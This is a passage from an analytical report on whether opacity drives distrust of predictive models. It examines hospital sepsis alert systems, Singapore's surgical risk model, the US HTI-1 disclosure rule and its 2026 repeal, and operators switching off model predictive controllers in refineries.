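This last complaint resembles the main fault of Epic's first sepsis model, which often raised the alarm after a doctor already suspected sepsis. Duke's team also used clinicians' actions as inputs, including antibiotics and lactate tests, because they improved the model's measured performance. The physician spotted this possible weakness from the timing of the phone calls alone, without being able to see how the model worked.

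The nurse's call only partly replaced an explanation. Physicians sometimes asked why the model rated a patient as high risk when the patient did not look septic, and the nurses could not tell them. Some physicians wanted to know how the model reached its predictions. Several asked to hear about the patients they had missed and Sepsis Watch had caught. One nurse also recalled that physicians at first feared being sued if they decided not to treat a patient who then developed sepsis.

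The nurses used Sepsis Watch throughout the pilot, but this is weak evidence of trust because using it was part of their job. One nurse recommended making the role optional. The physicians' views are more informative, since they were free to disagree with the score. Even when they did not trust the score, they reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner. The sample also favours the system, because three of the eight nurses and one of the seven physicians had helped to develop it.

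The team acted on some of the complaints. It stopped requiring nurses to call a physician who had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis. The people at Duke who heard the complaint could make this change themselves rather than ask a vendor for it.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

A home-built model may fit its own hospital and fail elsewhere. To find out, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran Sepsis Watch on past records from four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The records covered 205,005 encounters in 2020 and 2021. The preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives results for a range of alert thresholds. These are the figures at a threshold of 0.6:

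| Emergency department | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV | Alerts per day | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City | 3.8% | 0.92 | 84% | 20% | 29 | 4.2 hours |
| Barberton | 3.7% | 0.91 | 82% | 19% | 12 | 3.9 hours |
| Green | 1.0% | 0.96 | 91% | 13% | 3 | 5.3 hours |
| Wadsworth | 1.9% | 0.93 | 86% | 18% | 3 | 3.7 hours |

An alert counted as correct only if the patient met the sepsis criteria within 12 hours. The Green department's alerts were the least reliable because sepsis was rarest there. At a threshold of 0.1, Akron City would have had 147 alerts a day, about 47 for each real case.

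These are good results for a model tested outside the hospital where it was built, although most alerts were false. Like Sepsis-3, Duke's definition depends on what clinicians order, because a patient counts as septic only if someone has ordered a blood culture. This may explain some of the phone calls that annoyed the Duke physician, since ordering a culture could complete the criteria and turn the patient's card black. Valan and colleagues measured the warning time up to when the patient met the criteria. They did not check how well the model did before clinicians first suspected an infection, which is where the first Epic model failed.

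No clinician in Ohio saw the scores, so the study did not test whether staff there would have trusted them. Three of its 15 authors worked for Cohere Med, which has licensed Sepsis Watch from Duke. Hospitals that get Sepsis Watch through Cohere Med are using a vendor model.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) using five years of data from three hospitals. Like Sepsis Watch, it learns patterns in patients' records that precede sepsis. It is also designed to account for other illnesses that can look like sepsis, which reduces false alarms. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes its introduction at a 285-bed community hospital, where it replaced a rule-based alert that clinicians disliked.

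At clinicians' request, the team made TREWS hold its alert until a high-risk patient also showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This meant some alerts came later than they could have, but a physician who received one could find something wrong with the patient and did not have to rely on the prediction alone.

The physician responds to each alert by confirming that the patient has sepsis, dismissing the alert, or pausing it until more information is available. The same page lists the measurements that went into the score and puts a star beside the most important ones. The software chooses these by replacing each value in turn with the population average and checking how much the predicted risk changes. TREWS therefore offers a post hoc explanation, which Sepsis Watch does not.

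Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters and produced 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. Henry and colleagues note that with most such systems, either users respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts or the hospital needs dedicated staff. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's model in 2023, which, if correct, is an even sharper contrast with TREWS.

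Clinicians at Hopkins confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, and disagreed with the rest or put off a decision. That is a high share for a sepsis alert. At Michigan, 12% of alerts from Epic's first model were for real cases, although researchers there applied fixed criteria after the fact, while the Hopkins clinicians decided what was sepsis. Staff may have kept responding to TREWS alerts because they confirmed sepsis so often.

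Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses and found that none fully understood the machine learning behind TREWS. Some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the old alert had. The researchers were surprised that this did not deter the clinicians, who did not think that knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions and had little time to explore the list of important inputs. They came to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, or because a colleague or department head recommended it. Some wanted to know which patients' data the developers had used to build and test it, and whether those patients resembled their own.

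The interviewees had all used TREWS for at least six months and had agreed to talk about it, so the sample excluded anyone who had given up on it early. TREWS also alerted them only after symptoms were visible. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, the interviewees mentioned clinical trials, or seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert. They tolerated TREWS as a black box, but they might not tolerate a prediction they could not check at the bedside.

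### Whether TREWS saved lives

Adams and colleagues published the main study of patient outcomes in 2022. It covered more than 590,000 encounters, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. That is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies a death rate of about 17.6% without prompt confirmation. Another review, *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, adds that patients got antibiotics 1.85 hours sooner.

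These figures compare quick responses with slow or missing ones, which were not assigned at random. A physician may confirm an alert quickly because the case is obvious, the ward is quiet or the physician is especially attentive. Any of these could improve a patient's chances without help from TREWS. The researchers adjusted for the differences they measured, but it is hard to tell from a medical record how busy or attentive a doctor was. The comparison also does not measure the effect of having TREWS versus not having it, since the patients in both groups had an alert.

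*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the TREWS study a trial, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* correctly classes it as a cohort study. Of the 11 studies in that review, only three measured what happened when hospitals used the alerts, and only one was randomised. In that trial, at a hospital in Thailand, 68% of septic patients in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. It is therefore credible that alerts speed up treatment, but the evidence that TREWS itself reduced deaths is weaker than its results make it appear.

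Bayesian Health, a New York company, later began selling TREWS, and Henry and colleagues' paper lists the company among its affiliations. So the developers of both sepsis systems had some interest in showing that clinicians accepted them.

### CARES-ML in Singapore

Singapore General Hospital's CARES-ML (Combined Assessment of Risk Encountered in Surgery, Machine Learning) estimates a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of an operation and of needing more than 24 hours in intensive care. The hospital based it on a risk calculator it developed in 2018 and has used it routinely since 2023. Ang reports in *Singapore General Hospital assesses patients' surgery risk using predictive AI* that the model was more than 90% accurate in tests at the hospital. If this means the share of correct predictions, it tells us little, because so few patients die after surgery that a model predicting survival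 for everyone would also score above 90%.

In the hospital's own article, *AI ups accuracy in calculating surgical risks* (Goh, 2023), Associate Professor Hairil Rizal said that CARES-ML can do what no human can. The staff who used it were less enthusiastic. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm* (Thai, 2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and clinicians at the hospital's pre-admission centre between February and August 2025. They thought CARES-ML was promising for ambiguous cases, but in routine cases its generic risk estimates added little to what they already knew. Nobody had made clear what they should do about a high score, and using the model had become a procedural step.

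Users trusted CARES-ML less because they could not see what went into it and because there was little evidence that it improved outcomes. No outside vendor was keeping the inputs secret, and the trade press had named the main types, including medical history, a standard grading of physical fitness and test results. The hospital seems not to have passed this information on to its users, some of whom also complained of inconsistent training. A model built in-house can therefore be as opaque to hospital staff as a vendor's product.

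It is hard to say how much the opacity mattered, because the interviewees also described other problems. The interface was fragmented, and few people felt responsible for acting on the score because of unclear roles and professional hierarchy. Even if the hospital had published every input, a nurse who saw a high score would not have known whom to call. At Duke, a red card led to a chart review and a phone call, even though the nurse could not explain why it was red.

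The demand for evidence of better outcomes is easier to meet. The hospital's parent group, SingHealth, has registered a randomised trial, *Impact of Machine Learning-based Clinician Decision Support Algorithms in Perioperative Care*, in which one group of patients receives care guided by CARES-ML. A good result would give staff a reason to use the model even though it would be no easier to understand.

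### What clinicians want to know

Dutch researchers interviewed eight hospital clinicians and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI to learn what information clinicians need about such tools (Mingels, 2026, *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*). They also showed the interviewees three standard ways to describe a model, each filled in for the same example. The model card, which Google designed for developers, summarises a model's purpose, training data, test results and limits. Model Facts is a version for clinicians that Sendak and colleagues at Duke based on the fact boxes used for drugs. TRIPOD-AI is a checklist for scientific papers.

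The clinicians wanted to know where the training data came from, how many patients it included and whom the developers had left out, so they could judge whether their own patient resembled those patients. They found the AUC hard to apply and preferred error rates at the threshold where they would make a decision. One pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 can still have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity for a particular question. They also wanted specific warnings about when not to use a model. They liked the first page of Model Facts best and the model card least, but no format had everything they wanted.

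Mingels's *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the same interviews, puts more weight on action. The clinicians wanted guidance on how to use an output in their work more than technical transparency, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions but reported little support for dealing with a tool's errors. These findings fit the complaints in Singapore, where staff had a risk score but no instructions.

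Disclosure still matters even though the Dutch clinicians wanted guidance more than technical detail, because a supplier can withhold much of what they asked for. The evidence is thin, however. The researchers invited 26 clinicians, but only eight took part, all from specialist or academic centres. They were also describing what they would like to read, and several doubted that they or their colleagues would have time to read it.

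### Comparing home-built and bought models

The three hospital models are evidence against the simple claim that opacity alone determines whether practitioners trust a model. Duke's nurses and the Hopkins clinicians relied on models they could not follow, while the Singapore staff doubted a model that no supplier was hiding. A vendor's secrecy could still reduce trust in a model that a hospital buys, but its effect is hard to isolate here because other factors may explain the trust. Sepsis Watch had 8,000 hours of staff work behind it, and TREWS's alerts were right unusually often. None of the hospitals changed the explanation while keeping the model the same, as a controlled experiment can.

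*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* compares TREWS with the Epic model and gives much of the credit to clinicians' involvement in designing TREWS. It acknowledges that the two systems also differ in training data, target definition and institutional support. Sepsis Watch fits the same explanation. But hospitals that involve clinicians from the start probably also train them better and respond faster to complaints, so the benefits attributed to their involvement in design may come from good management in general.

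Published cases probably make home-built models look better than they are, because a hospital that builds a model and quietly abandons it has little reason to write a paper. The people who wrote about Sepsis Watch and TREWS had often built them. At Duke, five of the people who wrote the interview study were named inventors of the model, though they held no equity in the company that licensed it. Enthusiastic builders can also make a system work by answering questions, fixing faults and persuading colleagues, but a hospital that buys the same software does not get the builders with it.

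Companies have now taken on both sepsis models, which allows a better comparison, since hospitals could use the same software from a distant supplier. If clinicians at hospitals that buy TREWS or Sepsis Watch answer the alerts as often as those at Hopkins or follow them up as carefully as Duke's nurses, local ownership was not essential. The published figures do not settle this, because the Ohio study used old records and the TREWS usage figures come from hospitals where its developers could help introduce it.

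## The US disclosure rule for hospital prediction tools

None of the hospitals that built their own sepsis models changed what they told clinicians without also changing the model, so their experience doesn't show the effect of disclosure alone. A US federal rule called HTI-1 (Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability) came closer to testing this. From January 2025, it required suppliers of hospital record systems to describe the predictive tools they sold, but not to change them. If secrecy had made practitioners reluctant to use these tools, the rule should have had some effect on how much they relied on them. ONC, the agency behind the rule, has since decided to drop the requirement from 28 December 2026, partly because clinicians seldom looked at the descriptions.

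### What suppliers documented beforehand

Suppliers already told their customers a fair amount before the rule. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University checked Epic's documents for 12 of its most commonly used models against the 220 distinct reporting items in 15 published guidelines for model developers. Four reviewers graded the documents independently, and a fifth person settled their disagreements. The median document covered 39% of the items that applied to it, and the range was 31% to 47%.

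The 39% figure makes the documents look worse than they were, because no single guideline includes all 220 items. The median against individual guidelines was 54%, with a range from 15% to 71%. The reviewers also agreed on only 76% of their grades before the fifth person stepped in, so whether a document covered an item was often a matter of judgement.

What Epic left out matters more than the total. Its documents nearly always gave the outcome the model predicts, the intended clinical use, the AUC and the results of internal validation, which tests a model on data from the same source as its training data. Half of the documents or fewer covered items such as these:

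- how accuracy differed by age, sex, race or ethnicity
- results from external validation, and a plot showing whether predicted risks matched actual rates
- how the model dealt with missing data
- how anyone would monitor the model or update it
- when not to use the model, and when to stop using it
- whether the benefit of true alerts outweighed the harm of false ones
- the model's coefficients, meaning the weights in its formula.

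A hospital could therefore learn how well a model had worked on Epic's data, but usually not how well it had worked elsewhere. For the first sepsis model, hospitals most needed the results from elsewhere, because the model did much worse in outside tests than in Epic's own.

### Whom the rule bound

HTI-1 set conditions for certifying record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz. Hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's programmes for sharing health data, so a supplier would find it hard to sell to them without certification.

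According to ONC's guide for developers, *Decision support interventions* (2024), the rule covered any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis to support a decision. This included both simple regressions and neural networks. The record supplier had to describe these tools, but only those it supplied as part of its certified product, including models made by other companies.

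The rule exempted a model that a hospital bought separately and connected to its record system, even if the model's scores appeared on the same screen as Epic's. It also exempted models that the hospital had built. For these models, the record system only had to provide fields where the hospital could enter its own description. The exemption was large, since most hospitals using predictive AI have some models from firms other than their record supplier.

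ONC did not test whether the descriptions were accurate or complete. Developers decided for themselves whether a tool met the definition, then attested their compliance to a certification body, which verified only that they had attested.

### What suppliers had to describe

The rule listed 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool. They fall into nine groups.

| Kind of information | Attributes | What the supplier had to describe | Which could it mark as unavailable? |
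|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and output | 4 | The developer, who funded the work, what the output is and its type | None |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | None |
| Limits | 2 | Uses to avoid, known risks and limitations | None |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | Rules for including patients, demographic inputs, how representative the patients were, relevance to the intended setting | None |
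| Fairness in development | 2 | Efforts to make the output fair and to reduce bias | None |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the model on outside data, where, how and on which patients | All four |
| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on data from the training source and on outside data, and studies of patient outcomes | Three (all but the results from the training source) |
| Monitoring | 4 | How the supplier tracks accuracy and fairness, and the results on local data | Two (the local results) |
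| Updates | 2 | How often the supplier updates and corrects the model | Both |

The list filled several of the gaps that the Stanford researchers had found, including fairness, uses to avoid and monitoring, but not all of them. A supplier still did not have to disclose the formula, a calibration plot or how it handled missing data. The supplier also chose its own measures of accuracy, because *Decision support interventions* specified none, so a single AUC could be enough.

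The supplier could mark 11 of the 31 attributes as unavailable, most of them about performance outside its own data. The exemption is reasonable because a supplier cannot report results from tests that have not been run. A "not available" entry under external validation is also useful to a purchasing committee because it shows that the supplier has no outside results to offer. In September 2024, ONC extended this option beyond the 11 attributes, telling developers to enter "Unknown" for any attribute they could not find after due diligence, especially for older tools.

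The rule would probably not have exposed the main faults of Epic's first sepsis model. The AUC in Epic's own documents would have met the requirement for measured performance. The attributes on inputs covered only nine kinds of patient data, such as race, sex, date of birth and social circumstances, but not medications. Epic could therefore have met the minimum without revealing that the model counted antibiotics towards the risk of sepsis. A committee that read the whole card would have learned more about the training patients, but not that the warnings came late.

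### How users reached the information, and the duty to manage risk

The supplier had to write the descriptions in plain language and keep them up to date, but it could choose the format. HIMSS described the information as available to end users through direct display, drill-down or a link. But the final rule required the software to give access only to "a limited set of identified users", and according to ONC's guide, each organisation could choose who those users were. A hospital could therefore comply by giving access to its IT administrators but not to ward staff.

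The rule also required developers to analyse each predictive tool they supplied for risks to validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. They then had to reduce those risks and set policies for how they acquired, managed and used data. From January 2025 they also had to review these practices and the source attributes regularly. These requirements might have done more for patients than the descriptions did, because they could have led developers to fix faults that no customer had noticed. But customers had little way of judging how well a developer was meeting them.

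The rule was also poorly designed for learning what clinicians did with predictions. It required record software to let users give feedback on rule-based alerts, such as clinical guideline reminders, and to let the hospital export that feedback with the action taken, the user and the date. It did not require this for predictive tools.

### Who was testing the models

In a 2023 national survey, conducted before the rule took effect, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, according to an analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues. Of these hospitals, 79% had models from their electronic health record supplier, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. About half of all US hospitals (0.65 × 0.79 = 51%) therefore used the kind of product that HTI-1 would cover, and only about 40% (0.65 × 0.61) used predictive models and had tested any for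 accuracy locally.

In ONC's survey for 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 80% had models from their record supplier and 82% had tested for accuracy. The figure for testing in 2023 was 61%, but comparing the two may overstate the increase. The 2023 figure refers to tests on the hospital's own data, while hospitals answering in 2024 may have counted a broader range of checks. The 82% also includes hospitals that had tested only some of their models. The share that had tested all or most of them was 71%, so if the 2023 analysis applied a similarly strict standard, the true rise was about 10 percentage points. Both surveys also depend on what one respondent at each hospital believed or was willing to report, and by 2024 hospitals had heard much more about the need to test AI.

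Even if the increase was real, the descriptions could not have caused it, because suppliers did not have to provide them until the following January. At most, the increase reflected hospitals and suppliers preparing for the rule.

### Whether disclosure changed anything

There is little sign that the rule changed how much hospitals used vendor models. Richwine and colleagues found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025, the first year of required disclosure, compared with 71% in ONC's 2024 figures. The two analyses may not have counted hospitals in the same way, so the small drop is not evidence of a decline. But if secrecy had been keeping many hospitals away, we would expect at least some increase.

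Disclosure also didn't quickly end the use of a weak product. More than 100 organisations were still running the first version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025, eight months after the disclosure duty began and four years after the Michigan validation. Some of them may have tuned the alert to suit their patients or been waiting to upgrade. But a hospital that had kept the model after seeing the published results was unlikely to drop it because of the supplier's description.

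The disclosure rule is a weak test of the claim that opacity causes distrust. It left the formula secret and did not require anyone to show the descriptions to nurses, and the surveys do not measure whether staff act on the scores. A better test would compare how often clinicians followed the same model's alerts before and after they gained access to its card. The rule tested whether giving documents to organisations changes which products they use, and so far it seems to have made little difference.

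### The repeal

In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed removing it. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a summary of the proposal, lists 34 of the 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. One revision would "fully remove" the requirements for AI model cards, the agency's new name for the descriptions.

The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC removed 14 criteria, revised seven and left 39 intact. ONC therefore abandoned most of the removals it had first proposed, but it still ended the model card requirement, dropping the source attributes, the duty to manage risk and the duty to keep both under review. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress on the rule,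 gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the requirement will have lasted just under two years.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the repeal, summarises the agency's case for it. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the compliance burden discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. It also pointed to the lack of public evidence that the cards had done any good.

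The EHR Association (2026), which represents suppliers of electronic health records, was pleased that the agency had adopted several of its recommendations, but its statement did not mention the cards. A large majority of public comments on the cards opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that ONC was focusing on the wrong readers, since the cards mainly served hospital teams responsible for governance, purchasing and safety.

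### Who needed to read the cards

ONC is very likely right about clinicians. In the interviews at Johns Hopkins and in the Netherlands, participants mentioned lack of time as an obstacle to reading this kind of information. Nonalgorithmic also accepts that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside.

But the cards could have been useful despite low use at the bedside. Pennic describes the old requirement as a display for clinicians at the point of care, whereas the rule let hospitals limit access to a few people. A committee member needs to read a card only once, before the hospital switches the model on. Suppose that ten committee members read a supplier's cards and reject half of its tools because of them, while the 1,000 nurses who use the remaining tools never open a card. A usage log would show that only about 1% of potential readers had looked, even though the committee had used the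 cards to decide which tools the nurses would have.

Most hospitals that use predictive AI have a committee to evaluate it, but that doesn't mean the committees used the cards. A committee without a statistician might file the card and approve the purchase anyway. The commenters' argument would be much stronger with examples of hospitals that turned down a tool, changed a threshold or ran a local test because of something on a card.

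We can conclude little either way from the lack of public evidence, because the cards had been in use for less than 12 months when the agency made its proposal. Hospitals had used Epic's sepsis model for years before the Michigan validation appeared, and that study covered only one product at one health system. The rule also gave ONC no standard data on how clinicians responded to predictions. It would have been easy to ask hospital committees in the next annual survey whether they had read the cards and what they did as a result.

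### Cost and the other regulators

The government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. According to Pennic, this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year indefinitely from 2027, at a discount rate of 7% ($108.1 million / 0.07 is about $1,544 million). The estimate covers all the criteria that the rule removes or revises, many of which have nothing to do with prediction, so it cannot show whether the cards were worth their cost.

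The argument about burden still has some merit. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC expects lower barriers to entry to increase competition and give hospitals more choice. HTI-1 may well have worked against small firms in one respect. A record supplier that bundled another company's model became responsible for describing it and managing its risks, which gave the supplier a reason not to bundle it.

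On the other hand, one card could serve every hospital that used the product. If hundreds of hospitals now ask for the same facts separately, the total cost could be higher, and hospitals could bear more of it. A fair estimate would also subtract from the suppliers' savings the cost of any bad purchases that a card would have prevented, but nobody knows that cost.

ONC's weakest reason is that other regulators oversee safety. Nonalgorithmic points out that many decision-support tools inside record systems fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The only federal protection left for those tools is the rule against discrimination, which addresses unequal treatment rather than overall accuracy, so a sepsis model that performed equally poorly for every group of patients could satisfy it.

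### What hospitals can still obtain by contract

The repeal ends suppliers' duty to disclose, but they may still do so voluntarily. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the source attributes they care about into the purchase agreement and to require them again with every model update. For tools already on the market, this should require little extra work from suppliers, because they have had to prepare the descriptions since 2025.

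A hospital that negotiates its own terms can also ask for more useful things than HTI-1 did. The record of Epic's sepsis model suggests several:

- the exact definition of a case, and the time at which the supplier counts it as having begun
- the full list of inputs, with a mark against any that depend on a clinician's order
- sensitivity and positive predictive value at each threshold the hospital might use, with the number of alerts per day
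- accuracy on scores from before clinicians first suspected the condition
- a period of parallel running on local patients, with the right to cancel if the results are poor
- notice before the supplier changes the model, and permission to publish local results.

None of these requires the supplier to reveal its formula. A supplier worried about copying could therefore agree to all of them, though it might need some persuading to share the list of inputs.

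Not every hospital can insist on answers from its supplier. A large academic centre can make demands, and a supplier may value its name as a customer. A small hospital that gets its models with its record system has little to bargain with, since it will not replace the whole system over one risk score. It is also less likely to employ anyone who could analyse the answers. HTI-1 gave small hospitals the same model card as famous ones without any negotiation, and this is probably the most important loss from the repeal.

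Hospitals can do some of the checking without the supplier's help by recording how often staff override a model's alerts or reverse its outputs. WISeR, Medicare's trial of AI in approving treatments, shows how informative such records can be. According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not (22 of 38 percentage points). This calculation did not require the vendors' formulas, but it took a lawsuit to make the records public.

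Small hospitals could share the cost of this work by pooling their records or using the same outside reviewer. Some insurance regulators already rely on a common reviewer for hurricane models whose formulas stay secret.

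## Predictive control in refineries and chemical plants

Many of the vendor models in refineries and chemical plants adjust valves and feed rates by themselves, often every minute. An operator who distrusts one has to switch it off, whereas a nurse who distrusts a risk score can ignore it. Engineers have complained for more than twenty years that operators switch these controllers off, and one of their usual explanations is that operators don't understand what the controller is doing. This supports the claim that opacity causes rejection more directly than the hospital cases do. But nearly all the testimony comes from people who design, install or support controllers, many of them at supplier companies, and very little comes from operators.

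### How the controller works

Model predictive control (MPC) runs many parts of a process together. The controller adjusts inputs, such as valve openings and steam pressures, to keep outputs, such as temperatures and product purity, on target or within limits. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) dates the method to around 1980 and reports that several companies were selling software for it by 1997. AspenTech and Honeywell are two of the suppliers.

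*Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) describes the basic cycle of this kind of control. The controller reads the current state of the plant, and a model forecasts the outputs over the coming minutes or hours. An optimiser then searches for the series of input changes that minimises an objective function while staying within the limits. The controller makes only the first of these changes. The plant never responds exactly as forecast, so at the next step the controller takes new readings and calculates a new plan.

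In simple form, the optimiser minimises

J = Σ w × (forecast output − target)² + Σ s × (change in input)²

The first sum covers every output at every future step, and each weight w sets how much a miss on that output matters. The second sum covers every planned change to an input. Its weights s penalize large, sudden changes, which could make the plant unstable or unsafe.

Commercial packages usually have a second optimiser that sets the targets. It finds the steady state with the highest profit, calculated as the value of the products minus the cost of feed and utilities. This state is normally at several limits at once. In *Switching off* (Boder), a consultant who installs these systems compares them to cruise control. A driver can set 69 mph on a 70 mph motorway because the car holds its speed more steadily than a person would.

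Secrecy matters much less here than with the hospital models. Engineers build the plant model by making small deliberate changes to the inputs and recording what happens, which took about four days on one unit at a Saudi Aramco refinery. The customer's engineers can therefore read the model, but its size makes it hard to follow. At the Parkland refinery in Burnaby, Canada, the controller for the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, has 44 inputs (counting disturbances it can measure but not change) and 64 outputs. The table of each input's effect on each output has 2,816 entries, though many are zero. Operators, who mostly lack the engineers' training, have to judge the controller by the changes it makes.

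### A correct move that looks wrong

Forbes and colleagues use a paper machine to show how a good move can look like a mistake. The machine dries paper in two steam-heated sections, with a moisture reading after each. Steam in the first section affects both readings, while steam in the second affects only the final one. The numbers here are invented to keep the arithmetic simple:

- An extra 10 psi of steam in the first section lowers both readings by 1 percentage point.
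- An extra 10 psi in the second section lowers the final reading by 1 point, but that section is only 5 psi below its limit.
- Wetter paper arrives, which puts the first reading 1 point above target and the final reading 2.5 points above.

The second section can remove 0.5 points before it reaches its limit, which leaves the final reading 2 points too high. If the first section's steam rises by 10x psi, the remaining errors are 1 − x and 2 − x. With equal weights and no penalty for changing the inputs, the controller minimises (1 − x)² + (2 − x)², which gives x = 1.5. Older control systems use two separate loops, each controlling one reading.

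| | Two separate loops | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Steam in first section | +10 psi | +15 psi |
| Steam in second section | +5 psi (at limit) | +5 psi (at limit) |
| First reading | On target | 0.5 points too dry |
| Final reading | 1 point too wet | 0.5 points too wet |
| Sum of squared errors | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An operator watching the first reading would see it return to target and then keep falling as the controller added more steam, so the controller would seem to have overreacted. But an operator who switched it off and put the first reading back on target would double the error in the finished paper. If the plant gave the final reading three times the weight of the first, the best move would look even stranger, because it would add 17.5 psi of steam and leave the first reading 0.75 points too dry.

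The move makes sense to anyone who knows that the second section has reached its limit. Forbes and colleagues say that some operators see this at once but many do not, and that larger systems are much harder to explain.

### Why operators switch it off

In a large controller, finding the limit responsible for a move can take a long search. Elnawawi works through a small case with three inputs and four outputs, in which an output that the plant wants to keep high has dropped. Only one input affects that output, and it is not at a limit, so the controller must have changed it for another reason. The cause is a different input stuck at its lower limit, which is linked to the dropped output only through other inputs and outputs. Someone who didn't know the process would have to check all seven variables. At Burnaby, a single variable can be linked to about 30 others.

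Operators often set a controller's limits themselves. They may narrow a variable's permitted range because an instrument is faulty, then forget to widen it again weeks later. Boder was once called in to a refinery where the optimiser for a catalytic cracker had been off for some time. The operators had gradually tightened so many limits that the optimiser had no room to improve anything. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers. Operators who tighten limits because they distrust a controller make it perform worse, which gives them more reason to switch it off.

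A controller can also get worse as the plant changes. Feedstock varies, equipment wears out and sensors degrade, so the model's forecasts become less accurate. An operator who rejects a controller for this reason is judging it correctly. Engineers can retest the plant and refit the model, but this takes time and can disrupt production. Forbes and colleagues cite a survey in Japan in which 33% of MPC users called dealing with deteriorating performance a major problem.

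Because operators are responsible for safety, they are less tolerant of surprises. Ranjan and Kaisare note in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions* that a controller's moves can be completely inappropriate after a failure or in conditions its designers didn't plan for. A strange move may therefore be a clever trade-off or a serious mistake, and the operator may have little time to find out which.

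*Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) describes an example from refinery visits in which a blower failed and a catalytic cracker lost half its air supply. As the temperature fell, a simple control loop added hot catalyst, which normally raises the temperature but makes matters worse when air is short. The official procedure was to enter a falsely low temperature target so that the loop would not add more catalyst. This was an ordinary loop, not model predictive control (MPC), and knowing how it worked allowed people to keep it running safely even though its normal response was wrong in this situation.

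Such a workaround is harder to find for a controller with dozens of variables. Krebsbach and Musliner report that operators typically turn advanced control off during an upset, because it must be either fully on or fully off. The operators then take over a plant that the optimiser has been running close to its limits, which leaves them little room for error.

Boder lists about a dozen reasons why operators switch off controllers, and lack of understanding is only one of them. Most of the others are faults in the controller, such as a missing limit, a wrong model or bad tuning. Some operators prefer to run the unit themselves. Boder thinks it is reasonable for people to switch off a controller that nobody has taught them to use, and has met operators who missed the training because they were on leave. Forbes and colleagues report that controllers at Saudi Aramco are clearly better used where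 operators attend basic training and talk regularly with engineers. They give no figures, and those sites may also be better managed in other ways.

Another remedy is to make the controller easier to follow. Forbes and colleagues describe the advantages of splitting a large controller into several small ones, which operators can understand and switch off separately. They also note that many engineers choose simple models that a non-expert can check for plausibility, even if the fit is slightly worse. Duke's clinical leaders made the opposite choice with Sepsis Watch, but that model only prompted a nurse to read a chart, while a process controller adjusts the plant before anyone has reviewed the change.

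### How often controllers are off

Few published figures show how much of the time advanced controllers are on, and several come from companies that sell help with keeping them on. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites a Shell survey that found an average of 86%, and a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon that found an average of 77%. These averages are equivalent to the controllers being off for about three and a half and five and a half hours a day, respectively.

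The same article estimates that 25% of MPC projects fail within months of starting up, and another 40% fail within about three years for lack of support and monitoring. These figures are hard to reconcile with average uptimes of around 80%. The surveys may have left out controllers that plants had abandoned, or the "failed" controllers may still have been on but no longer worth much. Honeywell's *Sustaining Advanced Process Control Benefits with Digital Twin Enabled Platforms*, a white paper for a monitoring product, cites a survey in which benefits fell by 30% to 50% within three years.

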